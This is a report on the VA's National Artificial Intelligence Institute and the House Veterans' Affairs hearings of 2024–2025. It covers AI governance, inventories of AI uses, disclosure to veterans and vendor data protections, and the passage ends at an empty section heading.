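# The VA National Artificial Intelligence Institute before the House Veterans' Affairs Committee

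## The institute, the hearings and the rules in force

The National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII) is the unit of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that develops, tests and gives guidance on artificial intelligence in veterans' health care. It belongs to the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs VA's hospitals and clinics and treats more than nine million patients. In 2024 and 2025, two successive heads of NAII answered questions at three hearings of the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, which oversees the department. Lawmakers asked who decides which AI tools VA uses, whether veterans know when software analyzes their records, how VA protects those records, and how it would notice if a tool was doing harm.

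### The institute and its leaders

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) set up the National Artificial Intelligence Institute (NAII) in November 2019 as a joint initiative of the Office of Research and Development and the Secretary's Center for Strategic Partnerships. Its task was to choose and carry out AI research that mattered to veterans, with advice from other agencies, industry, nonprofits and universities. Gil Alterovitz led it from the start. VA had made him its director of AI that July, FedScoop reported.

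NAII's name suggests a wider remit than it has. At the first hearing, Representative Keith Self of Texas asked Alterovitz whether NAII had jurisdiction over AI development for the whole nation. Alterovitz replied that it was the institute within VA, and that to his knowledge no single department was in charge of developing all AI (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *The Future of Data Privacy and Artificial Intelligence at VA*, official transcript, 2025).

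NAII began as a research body. In August 2022 its web page was still on the VA Office of Research and Development's site and described a program to place staff with AI experience in medical centers and offices around the country. By September 2025 the institute was part of VHA's Digital Health Office.

VA's Chief AI Officer, not NAII, runs AI for the department as a whole. That officer sits in the Office of Information and Technology, which is responsible for VA's computer systems. Alterovitz (2023) gave the department-wide title as his own in slides from July 2023. By January 2024 Charles Worthington, who was also VA's Chief Technology Officer, held it, and Alterovitz was chief AI officer for VHA only. According to the *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) by VA's independent Office of Inspector General (OIG), the two offices were small teams that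 shared the work on health care AI during 2025 "without a formalized governance relationship".

Alterovitz still used the title of director on April 11, 2024, in *AI in Health Care at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA)* (Alterovitz, 2024), but he gave up the post by the end of that year. His successor, Evan Carey, is a statistician and epidemiologist who had been deputy director of NAII's AI Network since 2023. Carey's official biography for the 2025 hearing, *Evan Carey, PhD* (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2025), dates his appointment to 2024 and gives his title as acting director, so NAII had been without a permanent head for at least eight months when he testified.

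VHA has since begun a reorganization called RISE. In the department's announcement, Secretary of Veterans Affairs Doug Collins complained that redundant layers of leadership slowed decisions and confused priorities. The Military Officers Association of America's *Major VHA Reorganization Aims to Improve Veteran Care and Access* describes a three-way split, with policy and oversight at headquarters, operations and standardization in a new Medical Operations Center, and delivery of care through regional structures. NAII both writes guidance and runs pilots in medical centers, so its work falls under more than one of these parts, and its eventual place remains unclear. In June 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General still placed it under the Digital Health Office. A May 2026 memorandum from the Under Secretary for Health also gave NAII a new duty, to co-chair with the Chief AI Officer's staff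 a workgroup that is to write guidance on the clinical use of AI chat tools by April 2027.

### Three hearings

Two subcommittees took up AI at VA. Republicans held the majority throughout and chaired both, and the senior Democrat on each served as ranking member.

| Hearing | Chair and ranking member | VA witnesses | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2024, Technology Modernization: data privacy and AI | Matthew Rosendale (Montana); Sheila Cherfilus-McCormick (Florida) | Worthington; Alterovitz; John Oswalt, deputy chief information officer; Stephania Griffin, head of VHA's privacy office | Shane Tews, American Enterprise Institute |
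| February 15, 2024, Health: current state and future of AI at VA | Mariannette Miller-Meeks (Iowa); Julia Brownley (California) | Worthington; Alterovitz; Carolyn Clancy, assistant under secretary for health | Prashant Natarajan, author; Gary Velasquez, Cogitativo; Charles Rockefeller, CuraPatient; David Newman-Toker, Johns Hopkins |
| September 15, 2025, Technology Modernization: advancing care through AI | Tom Barrett (Michigan); Nikki Budzinski (Illinois) | Worthington; Carey | Sid Ghatak, National Artificial Intelligence Association; Mohammad Ghassemi, Michigan State University; Carol Harris, Government Accountability Office |

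Rosendale introduced the January 2024 hearing as his subcommittee's third on privacy. He wanted to learn what VA was already doing with AI and how it would adapt old procedures to a technology that vendors were building into all kinds of software. He expected it to be "extremely difficult" to control how VA's thousands of contractors applied AI. Two of the four VA witnesses were privacy officials, and much of the questioning was about misdirected files and exposed Social Security numbers, which did not involve AI.

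The second hearing took place seventeen days later. Miller-Meeks, a physician and Army veteran, said in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence at VA* (2025) that the earlier session had dealt with the pitfalls and that this one would focus on potential. She was worried about fragmentation. The subcommittee had heard that VHA's regional networks were running their own AI projects, some of which duplicated work elsewhere in VHA, and she wanted a single strategy that covered VHA from headquarters to individual medical centers.

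Some of the outside witnesses that day had ties to VA. Rockefeller's company, CuraPatient, had won NAII's first AI Tech Sprint, a short competition for outside teams to build tools for VA, and was connecting its software to VA patient records. Velasquez's company had tested its predictive models at VA. Natarajan had volunteered for eight years as an adviser at the San Francisco VA medical center. Their accounts of working with VA are informed, but they are not independent assessments.

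An auditor did testify in September 2025. Harris came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, and her testimony lets readers compare VA's description of its AI program with an outside one. Barrett opened by saying that the subcommittee's job was to see that VA used AI responsibly, safely and transparently, not to applaud its promise. In the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Budzinski called the review "a distraction" from VA's crumbling computer infrastructure, and possibly premature, because VA had not yet released some of its plans for following the new administration's AI policy.

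Neither Barrett nor Budzinski was on the subcommittee in January 2024, although Budzinski questioned VA's witnesses at the Health hearing that February. Of the members present in September 2025, only Cherfilus-McCormick had also attended the subcommittee's first session, so much of what VA had told the earlier panel was new to the people asking the questions.

The witness lists for all three hearings say that the head of NAII "accompanied" Worthington, who delivered every VA opening statement and submitted every VA written statement. Alterovitz and Carey testified only by answering questions, and they received several of those questions only because Worthington passed them along. Any claim about NAII in VA's prepared testimony is therefore Worthington's, even where it describes the institute's work.

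Worthington has since left too. In March 2026, Nextgov's *VA's top tech and AI official announces departure* (2026) reported his decision to leave, and MeriTalk reported that George Waddington would act as Chief Technology Officer from March 16. Worthington and Alterovitz together gave most of VA's answers on AI in 2024, and neither still holds the post in which he testified.

### What a subcommittee can do with an answer

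Witnesses took an oath at the January 2024 and September 2025 hearings, but the February 2024 transcript does not show the VA panel being sworn in. Federal law also punishes knowingly false unsworn statements to a congressional inquiry, so the oath makes less difference than it might seem. Sworn or not, a witness must know a statement is false to break these laws, so an official who describes a plan in good faith has not lied if the department later drops it.

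Witnesses who lack an answer usually offer to take the question "for the record", which means answering in writing after the hearing. VA's witnesses did this repeatedly, on subjects ranging from the data used to train VA's models to what happens to recordings made by software that listens to medical visits. The contents pages of the three printed transcripts list prepared statements, outside submissions and, for January 2024, a magazine article, but no written replies from VA. VA may still have replied, since a committee can receive an answer without printing it, but many of the questions have no answer in the transcripts.

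Members can also write to the department directly, but it may not reply. Budzinski closed the September 2025 hearing by pointing out that VA had not answered a June letter from Mark Takano, the full committee's senior Democrat. Takano had asked about access to veterans' data by six employees linked to the Department of Government Efficiency.

Members can also repeat their questions at later hearings. Rosendale sat in on the Health Subcommittee's hearing in February 2024 and again asked when VA would start telling patients about AI and whether anyone had ever rejected a proposed use of it, both of which he had raised in January. A second hearing makes it harder for officials to let a question lapse, but it does not compel them to act. When Rosendale told Alterovitz in January that disclosure to veterans "has got to be elevated to a top priority", he was making a request. To compel VA to act,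 Congress has to pass a law or attach a condition to the department's funding. Committees can subpoena documents and witnesses to get information, but they cannot use a subpoena to change VA's policy.

Near the end of the January hearing, Self objected that he had heard a great deal about executive orders and little about law, and he asked why the witnesses were using the orders as their baseline.

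### Principles and federal rules

Nearly all the AI-specific rules that VA's witnesses cited did come from the executive branch, and they changed between the hearings. The oldest is Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020 and which sets principles for trustworthy AI in federal agencies. VA built its own Trustworthy AI framework on that order, on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and on its existing data ethics policy. The department adopted the framework in July 2023. Under it, every use of AI at VA should be:

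- purposeful
- effective and safe
- secure and private
- fair and equitable
- transparent and explainable
- accountable and monitored

Worthington read out this list at the February 2024 hearing. His written statement for January punctuates the first two items as one, so the list appears to have five items, and a footnote gives seven differently worded "dimensions" of trustworthy AI. VA applies the six above. These principles are broad. "Fair and equitable", for example, specifies no error rate or test, so the framework's effect depends on the questions reviewers ask about each use case (a particular application of AI). Alterovitz said that NAII used a set of such questions to sort use cases by whether they were consistent with the principles.

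In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a much broader order on the safe development and use of AI. It required VA to hold AI Tech Sprints, two of them in 2024, according to Worthington. In January 2024, Alterovitz cited the order among the rules that the framework served, although the framework was three months older. He added that NAII was going to upgrade its process to take account of the order. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

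The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are run, issues the detailed instructions. Its memorandum M-24-10 appeared on March 28, 2024, six weeks after the second hearing. Worthington's written statement in January therefore referred to the memorandum as "upcoming", and several of VA's answers that winter describe arrangements the department was still setting up in anticipation of it. M-24-10 gave special treatment to AI uses it classified as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Memorandum M-25-21, issued on April 3, 2025, replaced those labels with a single category, high-impact AI, and was in force when Carey testified.

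Under M-25-21, as the VA Office of Inspector General quotes it, a use is high-impact when the AI serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding or significant effect" on, among other things, human health and safety. OMB's examples in health care include diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. That takes in most of what VHA does with AI: Harris testified that 72 percent of VHA's listed uses fell into the category. For each such use VA's minimum safeguards are to:

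- test the tool before deployment
- complete an AI impact assessment
- monitor performance and possible harm for as long as the tool is in use
- train the people who use it and assess their competence
- provide additional human oversight, with the ability to intervene and clear accountability
- offer consistent remedies or appeals
- consult end users and the public and act on what they say

These are more demanding than the six principles in one respect, because each is an action that an inspector can look for. But the same memorandum also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold back innovation, and to keep their precautions in proportion to the expected risk. A VA AI leader whom the inspector general interviewed took this to mean pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level".

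Whether a tool gets the safeguards therefore depends largely on how VA itself classifies it. VA applied the high-impact label and the safeguards to its ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. It did not apply the label to the two general-purpose chat tools that its clinicians also use to draft notes, and the inspector general later challenged that decision.

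## How VA decides which AI tools may be used

At the January 2024 hearing, Rosendale listed the bodies VA had set up for AI, said many of them looked like "talking shops", and asked who decided which projects to approve. Worthington replied that VA was in the early stages of governing AI as a separate category and was still documenting what its staff were doing. Rosendale asked again who made the final decision. In testimony that the committee later printed, Worthington and Alterovitz described several levels of review, of which some were still being tested and one had not yet started.

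### Layers of approval

At the lowest level, NAII was piloting AI oversight committees at four medical centers to see whether the arrangement could spread. VA's regional networks also did some work of their own, which Alterovitz did not describe. At headquarters, an AI Working Group belonged to the department's data governance structure, and the Data Governance Council looked at use cases that NAII staff had assessed. VA was about to add a more senior committee under Worthington and the deputy secretary, because OMB was going to require one. Research projects also went through institutional review boards, which protect study participants, and VA was trying out an AI module for those boards.

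Alterovitz said the levels let VA sort projects by risk. Worthington wanted headquarters to set consistent standards so that local staff could decide on small pilots and early-stage work. Neither official gave the threshold for sending a project to a higher level. Without one, a medical center that underestimated a tool's risk could decide on it without higher-level review.

Before any system went live with veterans' data, it also needed an authority to operate. Independent assessors tested the hardware and software, and an authorizing official decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This was the firmest check in the procedure because it applied to every system and the vendor had no part in the security audit. But it covered only security and privacy, so a tool that overlooked tumors could still pass.

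VA expanded this structure over the next year and a half. According to the *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), several regional networks had set up AI oversight subcommittees or were doing so, and the department had written an ethics assessment tool for reviewers. In September 2025, Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that VA was reviewing every use case at department level and that each one underwent an AI impact assessment. He did not want "every medical center buying its own version of the same product", so VA would run structured pilots and then buy for the whole department. In his written statement, he set a goal that all high-impact uses would meet the government's standards within the next twelve months.

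### The consistency test

Rosendale also asked Alterovitz how he identified bad AI use cases. Alterovitz pointed to NAII's list of questions, which staff used to label each use "consistent" or "inconsistent" with the Trustworthy AI principles and the executive orders they are based on. He gave no examples of the questions or of uses labeled "inconsistent."

Later in the hearing he said that when a project fell short, there was time to make a "consistency plan", under which staff went back for more answers and perhaps analyzed more data. A finding of "inconsistent" therefore did not necessarily stop the project.

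A standard list of questions makes each team explain what its tool is for and lets reviewers compare projects. Newman-Toker, the Johns Hopkins physician who testified in February 2024, thought the framework put VA in a better position than many other institutions, if VA followed the principles on safety, fairness and monitoring. He also wanted scientific proof that an AI system improved on current care before anyone relied on it. Alterovitz did not say whether teams had to provide such proof when answering NAII's questions.

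At the same hearing, Miller-Meeks described a tool that hospitals outside VA had used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. The team behind such a tool could give good answers about its purpose, its privacy protections and the doctor who checks each alert, but only a test against real cases would expose the problem.

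Two categories are also crude, because a gap in the paperwork and a danger to patients get the same label unless reviewers record how serious each problem is. Reviewers can assess only the uses that someone brings to them. Worthington told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs in February 2024 that AI features were arriving "incrementally" in products VA already used. A hospital could acquire one through a software update without anybody proposing a new use case.

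### Whether VA had ever rejected a use

Rosendale asked in January whether anyone had ever rejected an AI use case. Worthington began, "I would have to go back", and Rosendale moved on to how VA kept its decisions consistent. At the February hearing, Rosendale reminded Worthington of the question, but then turned to patients' consent and asked whether any veterans had rejected the use of AI. Worthington was not aware of specific examples.

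That reply was about veterans and did not answer the January question. Rosendale had changed the question, so the exchange is poor evidence that Worthington was dodging it. Still, the original question was a better test of whether VA's reviewers ever stop anything. Neither printed transcript from 2024 includes a written reply, and no member raised the question again in September 2025.

VA's 2025 inventory lists 72 AI uses as retired, meaning that their "development and/or use has since been discontinued", in the department's words as quoted by MeriTalk. That is almost one-third of the previous year's list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). But a project can also end because a contract runs out or a better product appears, so the figure does not show that a reviewer rejected any of them.

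Cherfilus-McCormick's staff had visited a site that used automation to help process benefits claims and had heard mixed opinions of it from employees. In January, she also asked whether VA was collecting feedback from those employees and how it measured how often the output fell short. Worthington was not familiar enough with the program to answer and offered to take both questions for the record.

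### From AI Tech Sprint to medical center

Self asked Alterovitz how many projects NAII had under way. Alterovitz said between 15 and 20, a few of which had become pilots in up to "four or so" medical centers. When Self asked how many were in widespread use, Alterovitz said "maybe like three", if widespread meant "across the network".

Alterovitz did not explain which network he meant. VA's hospitals form a national network, but NAII had its own AI Network, which then had four sites, in Washington, Long Beach, Kansas City and Tampa. If he meant NAII's network, "widespread" could describe a tool at only four sites.

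Self said the output he wanted was better health care for veterans. Alterovitz replied that an AI Tech Sprint produced results within 90 days if the product was good enough for VA to pursue a contract. He also said the three projects were already producing significant outputs. He did not name them or give a measurement, and Self's time was running out.

A company that wins a sprint may still have years of work to do before VA uses its product. CuraPatient makes software that guides patients through their care between appointments and summarizes information for clinicians. According to its co-founder, Charles Rockefeller, the company won NAII's first sprint in 2019. It then spent more than two years and thousands of hours on certification under FedRAMP, the government-wide security program for cloud services, and put 421 security controls in place. By February 2024 it had an authority to operate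 and had completed five of six planned connections to VA's systems, but it had not yet begun pilots, which were to start with veterans who had long COVID. Rockefeller said the system could move forward only with the full approval of the oversight committees, so the security approval had not settled whether VA would use it.

Rockefeller, a vendor, used his testimony to ask Congress for more flexible contracts and more funding. VA's witnesses had left the table before he spoke, so none of them confirmed or disputed his account. His complaint about slow security approvals is more persuasive than his praise for the product, because CuraPatient had already been approved and delays now hurt its smaller competitors more. *Veterans Affairs Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025) reported a similar complaint from VA officials, who said slow FedRAMP authorization had delayed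 their purchases of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

Velasquez, another vendor, told the Health Subcommittee that the path to operational use was "somewhat clouded". He said VA's central office and two regional networks had validated his company's predictions of which patients were at risk from postponed care, but the company was still discussing deployment with several networks.

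By then VA was running another sprint, with one track for ambient scribes, which draft notes from medical visits, and one for software that extracts information from paper records. The department had set aside nearly $1 million for contracts and licenses and planned another $1 million in prizes. Brownley asked how VA would turn sprint projects into tools for the whole system. Worthington said it would need suitable contracts, technical infrastructure and staff training, among other things, but gave no schedule. Miller-Meeks later asked why VA was offering million-dollar prizes if it needed people to clear the FedRAMP backlog. In September 2025, VA was about to pilot ambient scribes at ten sites.

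Buying a finished medical device could be quicker. GI Genius, which flags polyps during a colonoscopy and is authorized by the Food and Drug Administration, was in 106 VA facilities by February 2024. Alterovitz said that VA was well ahead with devices, which VHA's biomedical engineers handle. Tools that had to connect with several VA systems and offices were harder to adopt.

### Counting the uses

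In his second round of questions, Self returned to the number of use cases and asked why VA had given the House subcommittee a list of 128 and the Senate a list of 300. Worthington said that the inventory was a work in progress, that VA had compiled versions at different times for different OMB memoranda, and that it had probably grown. Alterovitz offered to clarify what the numbers could be, but Self cut him off because he did not want speculation.

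Later counts added to the confusion. The 2025 inventory came out at the end of January 2026, but some press coverage, including *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026), appeared months later.

| Count of AI uses | What it covers | Date given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | List for the House, with 21 uses in "advanced implementation" | January 2024 | Self, in House Committee on Veterans' Affairs |
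| 300 | List for the Senate | Cited in January 2024 | Self, in House Committee on Veterans' Affairs |
| Over 100, of which 40 operational | 2023 inventory | February 2024 | Worthington, in House Committee on Veterans' Affairs |
| 40, rising to 229 | 2023 and 2024 | September 2025 | Harris |
| 227, "nearly 100" more than the year before | 2024 inventory | September 2025 | Worthington, in House Committee on Veterans' Affairs |
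| 367 | 2025 inventory, including retired uses | January 2026; again in June 2026 | Nextgov/FCW; Oliverio |

GAO's starting figure of 40 matches the number of operational uses in VA's 2023 inventory, so the rise from 40 to 229 probably compares the tools in operation one year with everything on the list the next. Worthington's "nearly 100" fits the House list much better, since 227 is 99 more than 128. On that basis, the inventory grew by about three-quarters in a year rather than almost sixfold.

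The figure of 300 is harder to explain. Growth cannot account for it, because VA listed only 227 uses at the end of 2024. The Senate list may have used a broader definition of AI or included abandoned projects, but neither witness said so. VA also did not explain how the 21 uses in advanced implementation related to the 40 it called operational seventeen days later. The difference between 227 and 229 is trivial, and Worthington accepted 229 as approximately right when Luttrell put it to him.

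Oliverio wrongly describes all 367 uses in the latest inventory as operating. MeriTalk's breakdown lists 138 (38%) as deployed, 21 in pilots, 136 in development or acquisition, and 72 retired.

Some of the trouble came from how VA compiled its lists. In VA's *Pioneering the Future*, staff who worked on the inventory acknowledged "significant challenges with timelines and guidance interpretation". GAO had found in December 2023 that required information in the inventory was missing or incorrect. It recommended that VA correct the inventory and warned that VA might otherwise manage AI using faulty data. VA had not carried out the recommendation by September 2025. Changes in the number of deployed uses are a better measure of AI's growth at VA than changes in the headline totals.

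### Whether VA was ready

Of VHA's listed uses, 72 percent were high-impact, and Harris gave a figure of 64 percent for VA as a whole. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) supports the department-wide figure with an independent count of 145 such uses in the 2024 inventory under the older labels, which is 63 or 64 percent depending on the total. Most of VA's AI therefore needed the more demanding reviews, and the office responsible for VA's technology was shrinking.

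Harris said at the hearing that the Office of Information and Technology had "reduced staff by 931 staff". Her written statement attributes the number to VA's budget request for fiscal year 2026, which proposed a reduction of 931 full-time equivalents. Full-time equivalents measure budgeted working time, not the number of people who had left, so the extent of the office's staff reduction is less clear than the transcript suggests. The same request would have cut technology funding by about 4 percent, to $7.3 billion.

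Harris was more worried that VA lacked a full picture of its technology staff's skills, so it could not work out which skills it was missing. VA also had no permanent chief information officer, the official who sets priorities among technology projects. Harris called that "hugely problematic", since GAO had found that major projects needed steady leadership for three to four years. VA had yet to carry out 26 GAO recommendations on managing technology. These cover areas such as health records, software licenses and cybersecurity staff, so they are evidence of general weaknesses in VA's technology management, not of faults in particular AI tools.

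Budzinski saw potential in AI but was "not convinced that VA is prepared to deploy this technology just yet". She cited weak governance, the lack of a confirmed chief information officer, and a planned cut of at least 20 percent in the technology workforce.

Luttrell, a Republican from Texas, said that VA's 172 facilities worked in silos and that several had told him they lacked the infrastructure for AI. He asked whether VA should fix communication between sites first. In his best-known reply, Worthington said, "We cannot wait, because AI is here, whether we are ready or not." He said vendors would soon build AI into everything VA bought, so the department needed standard tools that every site could use. FedScoop's *VA leader eyes 'aggressive deployment' of AI as watchdog warns of challenges* took its headline from his opening statement, in which he also promised strong controls.

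Worthington was right that VA cannot keep AI out by declining to buy it, but that is a reason to strengthen reviews and does not justify every deployment. His example of a standard tool was VA GPT, which VA chose to offer to all its employees. According to the VA Office of Inspector General (2026), VA GPT is one of the two chat tools that VA did not class as needing the minimum safeguards.

When Budzinski asked about money and staff, Worthington said that VA had the resources for high-impact AI but that it was "a tough environment" in which projects competed with one another. He had been a little less confident in an April 2025 email to colleagues, published by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organization. He wrote that OMB's new memorandum largely matched VA's existing work but might mean "we need to resource the efforts even more".

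### Performance indicators

In February 2024, Miller-Meeks complained that it was hard to tell how VA was doing against the four objectives of its AI strategy. She asked whether the department would publish key performance indicators so that Congress and the public could follow its progress. Worthington said that VA would update the strategy in the coming year and that having indicators "would be a great idea", but he did not firmly promise to publish them.

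The new strategy appeared in October 2025, twenty months later. VA's *Building the Future* (2025) has five priorities: wider employee access to AI, redesigned workflows, better data and infrastructure, a trained workforce, and governance that veterans can trust. Whether VA has published the indicators Miller-Meeks wanted is unconfirmed.

In September 2025, Worthington said that VA aimed to give all its staff access to generative AI within twelve months, and that VA GPT users estimated it saved them an average of 2.5 hours a week. Neither figure shows whether veterans are getting better care, which is what Self had asked in January 2024.

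## Telling veterans about AI and protecting their data

In January 2024, Rosendale asked Alterovitz and Griffin, the head of VHA's privacy office, whether VA told veterans when it fed their health information into an AI model. He also asked whether VA told them when an analysis that affected them came from AI rather than a person. The committee heard versions of this question at all three hearings.

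### Notice and consent

Griffin said that federal privacy law, including the HIPAA Privacy Rule on medical information, was "technology neutral". VA had to tell patients how it collected, used and shared their data for purposes such as treatment and payment, but the law did not require a separate notice for each technology. Rosendale asked whether that meant VA did not tell patients about AI, and Griffin said that was correct. When he asked whether VA policy should require it, she said the Data Governance Council needed to look at the question more closely, and that informed consent might suit some uses.

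Her account of the law explains why VA had no such notice, but the law did not stop VA from telling patients more. Tews, the outside witness, said she would happily volunteer her records for AI analysis but would want to know about it. She assumed VA was probably already telling patients, although Griffin had just said it was not.

Rosendale raised the subject again, citing a project that used machine learning on veterans' genetic and other data to predict the outcome of surgery. He asked whether the patient would know if "man or machine" had made the prognosis. Alterovitz said participants in research gave informed consent through institutional review boards. For other uses, VA was piloting model cards, which he compared to a pamphlet explaining how a tool is used. Patients would get one version, and doctors who wanted to know more about how the AI worked would get another.

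Rosendale's next example was software that searched clinical notes for signs of suicide risk. He asked whether veterans knew about it, and whether knowing could affect what they told their doctors. Alterovitz said research participants "could be aware" from their consent forms, and that VA generally publicized its operational tools through the online inventory. When Rosendale said VA still had no consistent disclosure process that veterans signed off on, Alterovitz replied, "That is correct." FedScoop's *House Republicans scrutinize VA for lack of AI disclosures, inadequate contractor sanctions* reported that admission but suggested that veterans sign a consent form whenever their health care involves an AI tool. In the transcript, Alterovitz mentioned consent forms only for research.

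Nobody addressed Rosendale's point about candor, although it poses a problem for anyone designing a notice. A veteran who knows that software will read the doctor's notes may be less willing to mention suicidal thoughts, but one who finds out afterwards may trust VA less.

At the February hearing, Rosendale told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that everybody had seemed "very agreeable" to disclosure in January, and he asked when VA would introduce notification and informed consent. No VA witness had promised either. Worthington replied that VHA's ethics group was working on an approach and that he did not believe VA had a specific date in mind. He said VA was thinking of basing disclosures on the inventory, which he called "a pretty technical document" that would need work before patients could understand it. Rosendale said using AI without telling veterans or giving them a choice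 was dangerous and dishonest.

Worthington also pointed out that much of VA's AI was built into medical devices authorized by the Food and Drug Administration, such as ClearRead, which helps radiologists with chest scans. VA's ethicists would have to decide which uses needed new rules and which came under existing standards of care. This is a reasonable argument against asking for consent to every piece of software in a scanner, but a weaker one against notice, because VA could tell patients about ClearRead without asking permission to use it. Rosendale had asked for notice and consent together, and Worthington did not address them separately.

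By September 2025, VA was preparing to pilot its ambient scribe. Budzinski told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs she understood that patients would have to opt in, and she asked how VA would inform veterans about AI they did not encounter directly, such as in medical assessments or benefits decisions. Worthington said VA relied on its published strategy and inventory. When she asked whether VA had any way to draw veterans' attention to these documents, he said VA was always listening for veterans' feedback, which did not answer her question. He had called the inventory too technical for patients nineteen months earlier, but he mentioned neither a plainer version nor the model cards.

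### What each method tells a patient

| Method | When the patient learns of the AI | What the patient learns | Can the patient refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research consent | Before taking part | What the study involves | Yes |
| Opt-in consent for the scribe | Before the software is used | That AI will help with the notes of this visit | Yes |
| Model card | Whenever staff provide it | What a tool does and how VA uses it | Only if VA offers a choice as well |
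| Public inventory | Whenever the patient looks it up | That VA has listed the tool | No |

A model card could explain a tool better than a hurried conversation, but its value depends on when patients see it. Alterovitz did not say whether staff would hand out the cards before treatment or only when patients asked.

Worthington said the inventory would make VA one of the country's most transparent health systems. It is most useful to people who want to see VA's AI as a whole, such as journalists and congressional staff. A veteran would have to know it existed, search several hundred entries and work out which tools the local hospital used. The inventory still would not show whether any of those tools had analyzed that veteran's scan.

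Ghassemi, the Michigan State computer scientist, proposed something closer to a nutrition label. It would show patients which parts of a recommendation came from an AI model, an academic paper or a clinician's judgment. He said patients had a right to know this before consenting to care. The label would answer Rosendale's original question because it would describe the individual patient's care and not just the tool. But to produce it, VA would have to record what AI contributed to each decision, and Ghassemi did not say how much work that would take.

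### What veterans are told now

Oliverio (2026) reports in *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* that VA classifies 215 of the AI uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact, and that veterans may encounter AI without realizing it. But Navy veteran Markus Williams told Oliverio that a nurse had recently asked whether he minded AI helping with the notes of his appointment. He said he was not comfortable with it, and the nurse "didn't seem too happy". One appointment is weak evidence of how clinics usually handle consent. Williams was able to refuse, though a less confident patient might have agreed to avoid annoying the nurse. Robles (2026) reports in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* that VA plans to expand its AI scribe for medical notes under a department-wide contract. If it does, more patients will face the same choice.

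Veterans' advocates want more notice about AI. In the same Military Times article, a representative of the veterans' organization DAV said veterans should expect clear notification when AI is used in decisions about their care or benefits. Tim King, another veteran, said he needed to know what a tool "really does" before he could accept it.

VA's minimum safeguards for high-impact AI provide for appeals but include no explicit duty to tell each patient when AI has influenced a decision. That weakens the right of appeal, because patients who do not know AI was involved have less reason to question the decision.

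VA therefore seeks consent for research and for the scribe, and relies on a public list for most other uses. In its 2025 testimony, VA did not mention the general notice that Rosendale had asked for. Whether the model cards went beyond a pilot is unconfirmed.

### Penalties for vendors

Lawmakers also wanted to know where veterans' data might end up. Worthington said in his January 2024 written statement that VA held over 1,100 petabytes (1.1 billion gigabytes) of sensitive information. VA's health data included more than 10 billion medical images and what Worthington called the world's largest genomic database tied to medical records.

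Self told the committee that, according to his briefing papers, companies had used up the available data sets and now needed data that was not public. He asked how VA could stop its records from spreading across the commercial sector, since they seemed impossible to get back once they were out. Worthington said that contracts limited what vendors could do with the data, and that VA generally built and ran its models on its own systems.

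Self then asked what would happen to someone who released the data. Worthington passed the question to Oswalt, VA's chief privacy officer, who said every technology contract contained standard language on VA's expectations. Pressed for an example of a penalty, Oswalt said he had seen VA contracts canceled for nonperformance, and that "egregious activity" would probably go to the inspector general for investigation. The Dayton Daily News credited the answer about cancellation to Alterovitz, but the official transcript attributes it to Oswalt.

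Oswalt did not say that any of those cancellations had involved patient data. Self was dissatisfied and said VA should write severe penalties into its policy and contracts before it shared sensitive information. Miller-Meeks also wanted financial penalties, noting that a hospital could fire an employee for talking about a patient in an elevator. Tews suggested writing major fines into contracts. Fines are more practical than cancellation when VA hospitals cannot easily do without a vendor's product.

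Self's main example was Lighthouse, a VA program that lets outside partners connect their software to VA data. He said that one or more "claims sharks", a term for companies that charge veterans for help with benefits claims, had apparently made money from personal information. Worthington was not sure VA had called this a breach. He said VA's lawyers had found that some partners were not complying with Title 38, the part of federal law on veterans' benefits, and VA had removed them from the program.

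Self objected that removal gave partners an incentive to misuse data, because they could keep what they had gained and lose only their access. His reasoning is sound if a partner profited from the data, but Worthington confirmed only that partners had broken the rules and did not say what they had done with veterans' information.

VA had a more developed procedure for ordinary breaches. Local privacy or security officers logged each incident, Oswalt's staff investigated, and a department-wide team decided whether to offer credit monitoring. At the Asheville medical center in North Carolina, three people received files containing information on about 1,500 veterans. Two of the messages had apparently been read, and VA retrieved the third. Oswalt could not say how long the response had taken. Removing information from a model that a company has already trained is much harder than recalling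 an unopened message.

### The LAION question

Miller-Meeks asked whether VA trained AI on the LAION data set, a huge public collection of images gathered from the internet. She cited a 2022 Ars Technica article reporting that it included pictures from medical records without the patients' authorization. Worthington had not heard of LAION and asked Alterovitz, who offered to take the question for the record. The printed hearing contains no reply from VA. Alterovitz also said there was "not a standardized approach to doing that at this time". If he meant choosing training data, this was a significant admission, but nobody asked him to explain.

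Before answering no, VA would have had to ask its vendors as well, because it could avoid LAION in its own work and still buy a product from a company that had used it.

Miller-Meeks was equally concerned about data passing from VA's contractors into public collections. Worthington said VA's contracts were explicit about permitted uses, and that VA would try to keep veterans' data out of general-purpose models. In February, Rosendale asked him whether vendor agreements barred companies from monetizing the data. Worthington said he believed existing clauses let vendors use the data only for "very specific reasons", but that VA wanted to look at making the limits clearer because AI had made the data more valuable.

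### Contract limits and secured models

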